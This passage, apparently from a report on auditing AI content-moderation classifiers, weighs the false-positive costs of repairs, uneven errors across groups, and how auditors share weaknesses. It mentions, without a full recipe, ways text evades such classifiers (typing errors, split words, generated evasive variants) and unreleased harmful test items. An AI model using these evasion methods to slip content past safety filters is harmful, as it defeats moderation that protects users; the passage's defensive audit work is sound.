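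Peng and colleagues held refusals roughly constant, but many repairs increase false positives. In the earlier example, a platform received a million posts, and 10,000 of them broke its policy. Suppose a repair cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5% and raises the false-positive rate from 2% to 3%.

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Violations missed | 1,000 | 500 |
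| Permitted posts flagged | 19,800 | 29,700 |
| Precision | 31% | 24% |

An announcement could truthfully say that the repair halves the misses, but the repair also flags 9,900 more permitted posts to catch 500 more violations, or about 20 for each one. Under Hu's formula for weighing errors, it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 20 times as bad as a false positive. That may be true for a credible threat, but probably not for a mild insult.

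The trade-off is much worse for rarer violations. At the 0.04% rate that Markov and colleagues found for self-harm, a million posts would contain 400 violations. The same repair would catch 20 more of them but also flag nearly 10,000 more permitted posts, about 500 for each additional violation caught.

If the platform removes flagged posts automatically, 9,900 more people per million posts lose a post they were entitled to publish. If moderators check flagged posts first, most of those people only have to wait, but the moderators have 10,400 more posts to read, which takes about 87 hours at 30 seconds each.

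These errors are unevenly distributed, because classifiers often flag posts for naming groups that are targets of hate. Suppose that 5% of the permitted posts, or 49,500, mention such a group, and that half of the new false positives are among them. The false-positive rate for those posts rises from 2% to 12%, while the rate for all other posts rises only to about 2.5%. The overall rate still rises by one percentage point. The repair may also help members of that group most, since the missed posts attack them, but the members who no longer see an insult aren't necessarily the ones whose descriptions of insults are blocked.

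A developer should therefore report the false-positive and false-negative rates for each group and language before and after a repair. It could also compare the two versions at the same false-positive rate. If the new version still misses fewer violations, the classifier has improved. Otherwise, the developer could have achieved as much by lowering the old version's threshold.

Whether better enforcement benefits users depends on what the policy forbids. Sangfor's categories, which follow the content rules where its customers operate, include denying fundamental state institutions and damaging the country's reputation. A user who wants to criticise the government may prefer a less accurate classifier.

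### How much detail a repair needs

An auditor can name a type of weakness without sending the posts that revealed it if the developer can produce examples without help. Chen and colleagues used free software to generate eight common kinds of altered text, including typing errors and split words, so an auditor who found a weakness to one of these would only need to name it. The name may also be enough when the fix doesn't involve training, such as having people review all posts in one language.

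Developers need the actual items when a short description is too vague. A developer who reads "misses help with gambling" can't tell whether an explanation of betting odds should count, and the acceptable items must closely resemble the harmful ones for the classifier to learn the difference. Developers also need the items when they can't generate convincing ones themselves, as Sangfor found with the language that defeated its automated process. In that case, the auditor's examples may be the best training data available.

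The number of examples required is often small. Peng and colleagues used one per type, and Sangfor used about 30, together with a description. An auditor who has found 84 misses could give the developer 30 and keep 54 for the retest. If the repaired classifier catches the 30 but still misses most of the 54, it has learned the examples rather than the type of weakness. The auditor would still need new posts to estimate the overall miss rate, because the old version missed all 54.

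Generated variations mostly resemble the examples they came from, so a fix based on them may not correct other weaknesses. The programs that Lal and colleagues tested rarely found new kinds of failure, so developers will probably still depend on users and human testers to report them.

Automated repair also creates a security problem. A program that turns 30 evasive posts into thousands of similar ones is close to the kind of generator that an auditor would withhold. The developer should keep the program and its output as secure as the original report, even after the classifier is repaired, because other companies' classifiers may still have the same weakness.

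Ming and colleagues published all nine of their test sets, including the harmful items. This lets outsiders check part of their work and gives other developers examples they can use to fix their own guards. But eight open-source guards they tested all had an F1 below 28 on the false claims about territory, so many of those items probably still get past them. A safer release would have published the acceptable items, which anyone could use to test for over-blocking, and sent the harmful ones to the developers of the other guards first.
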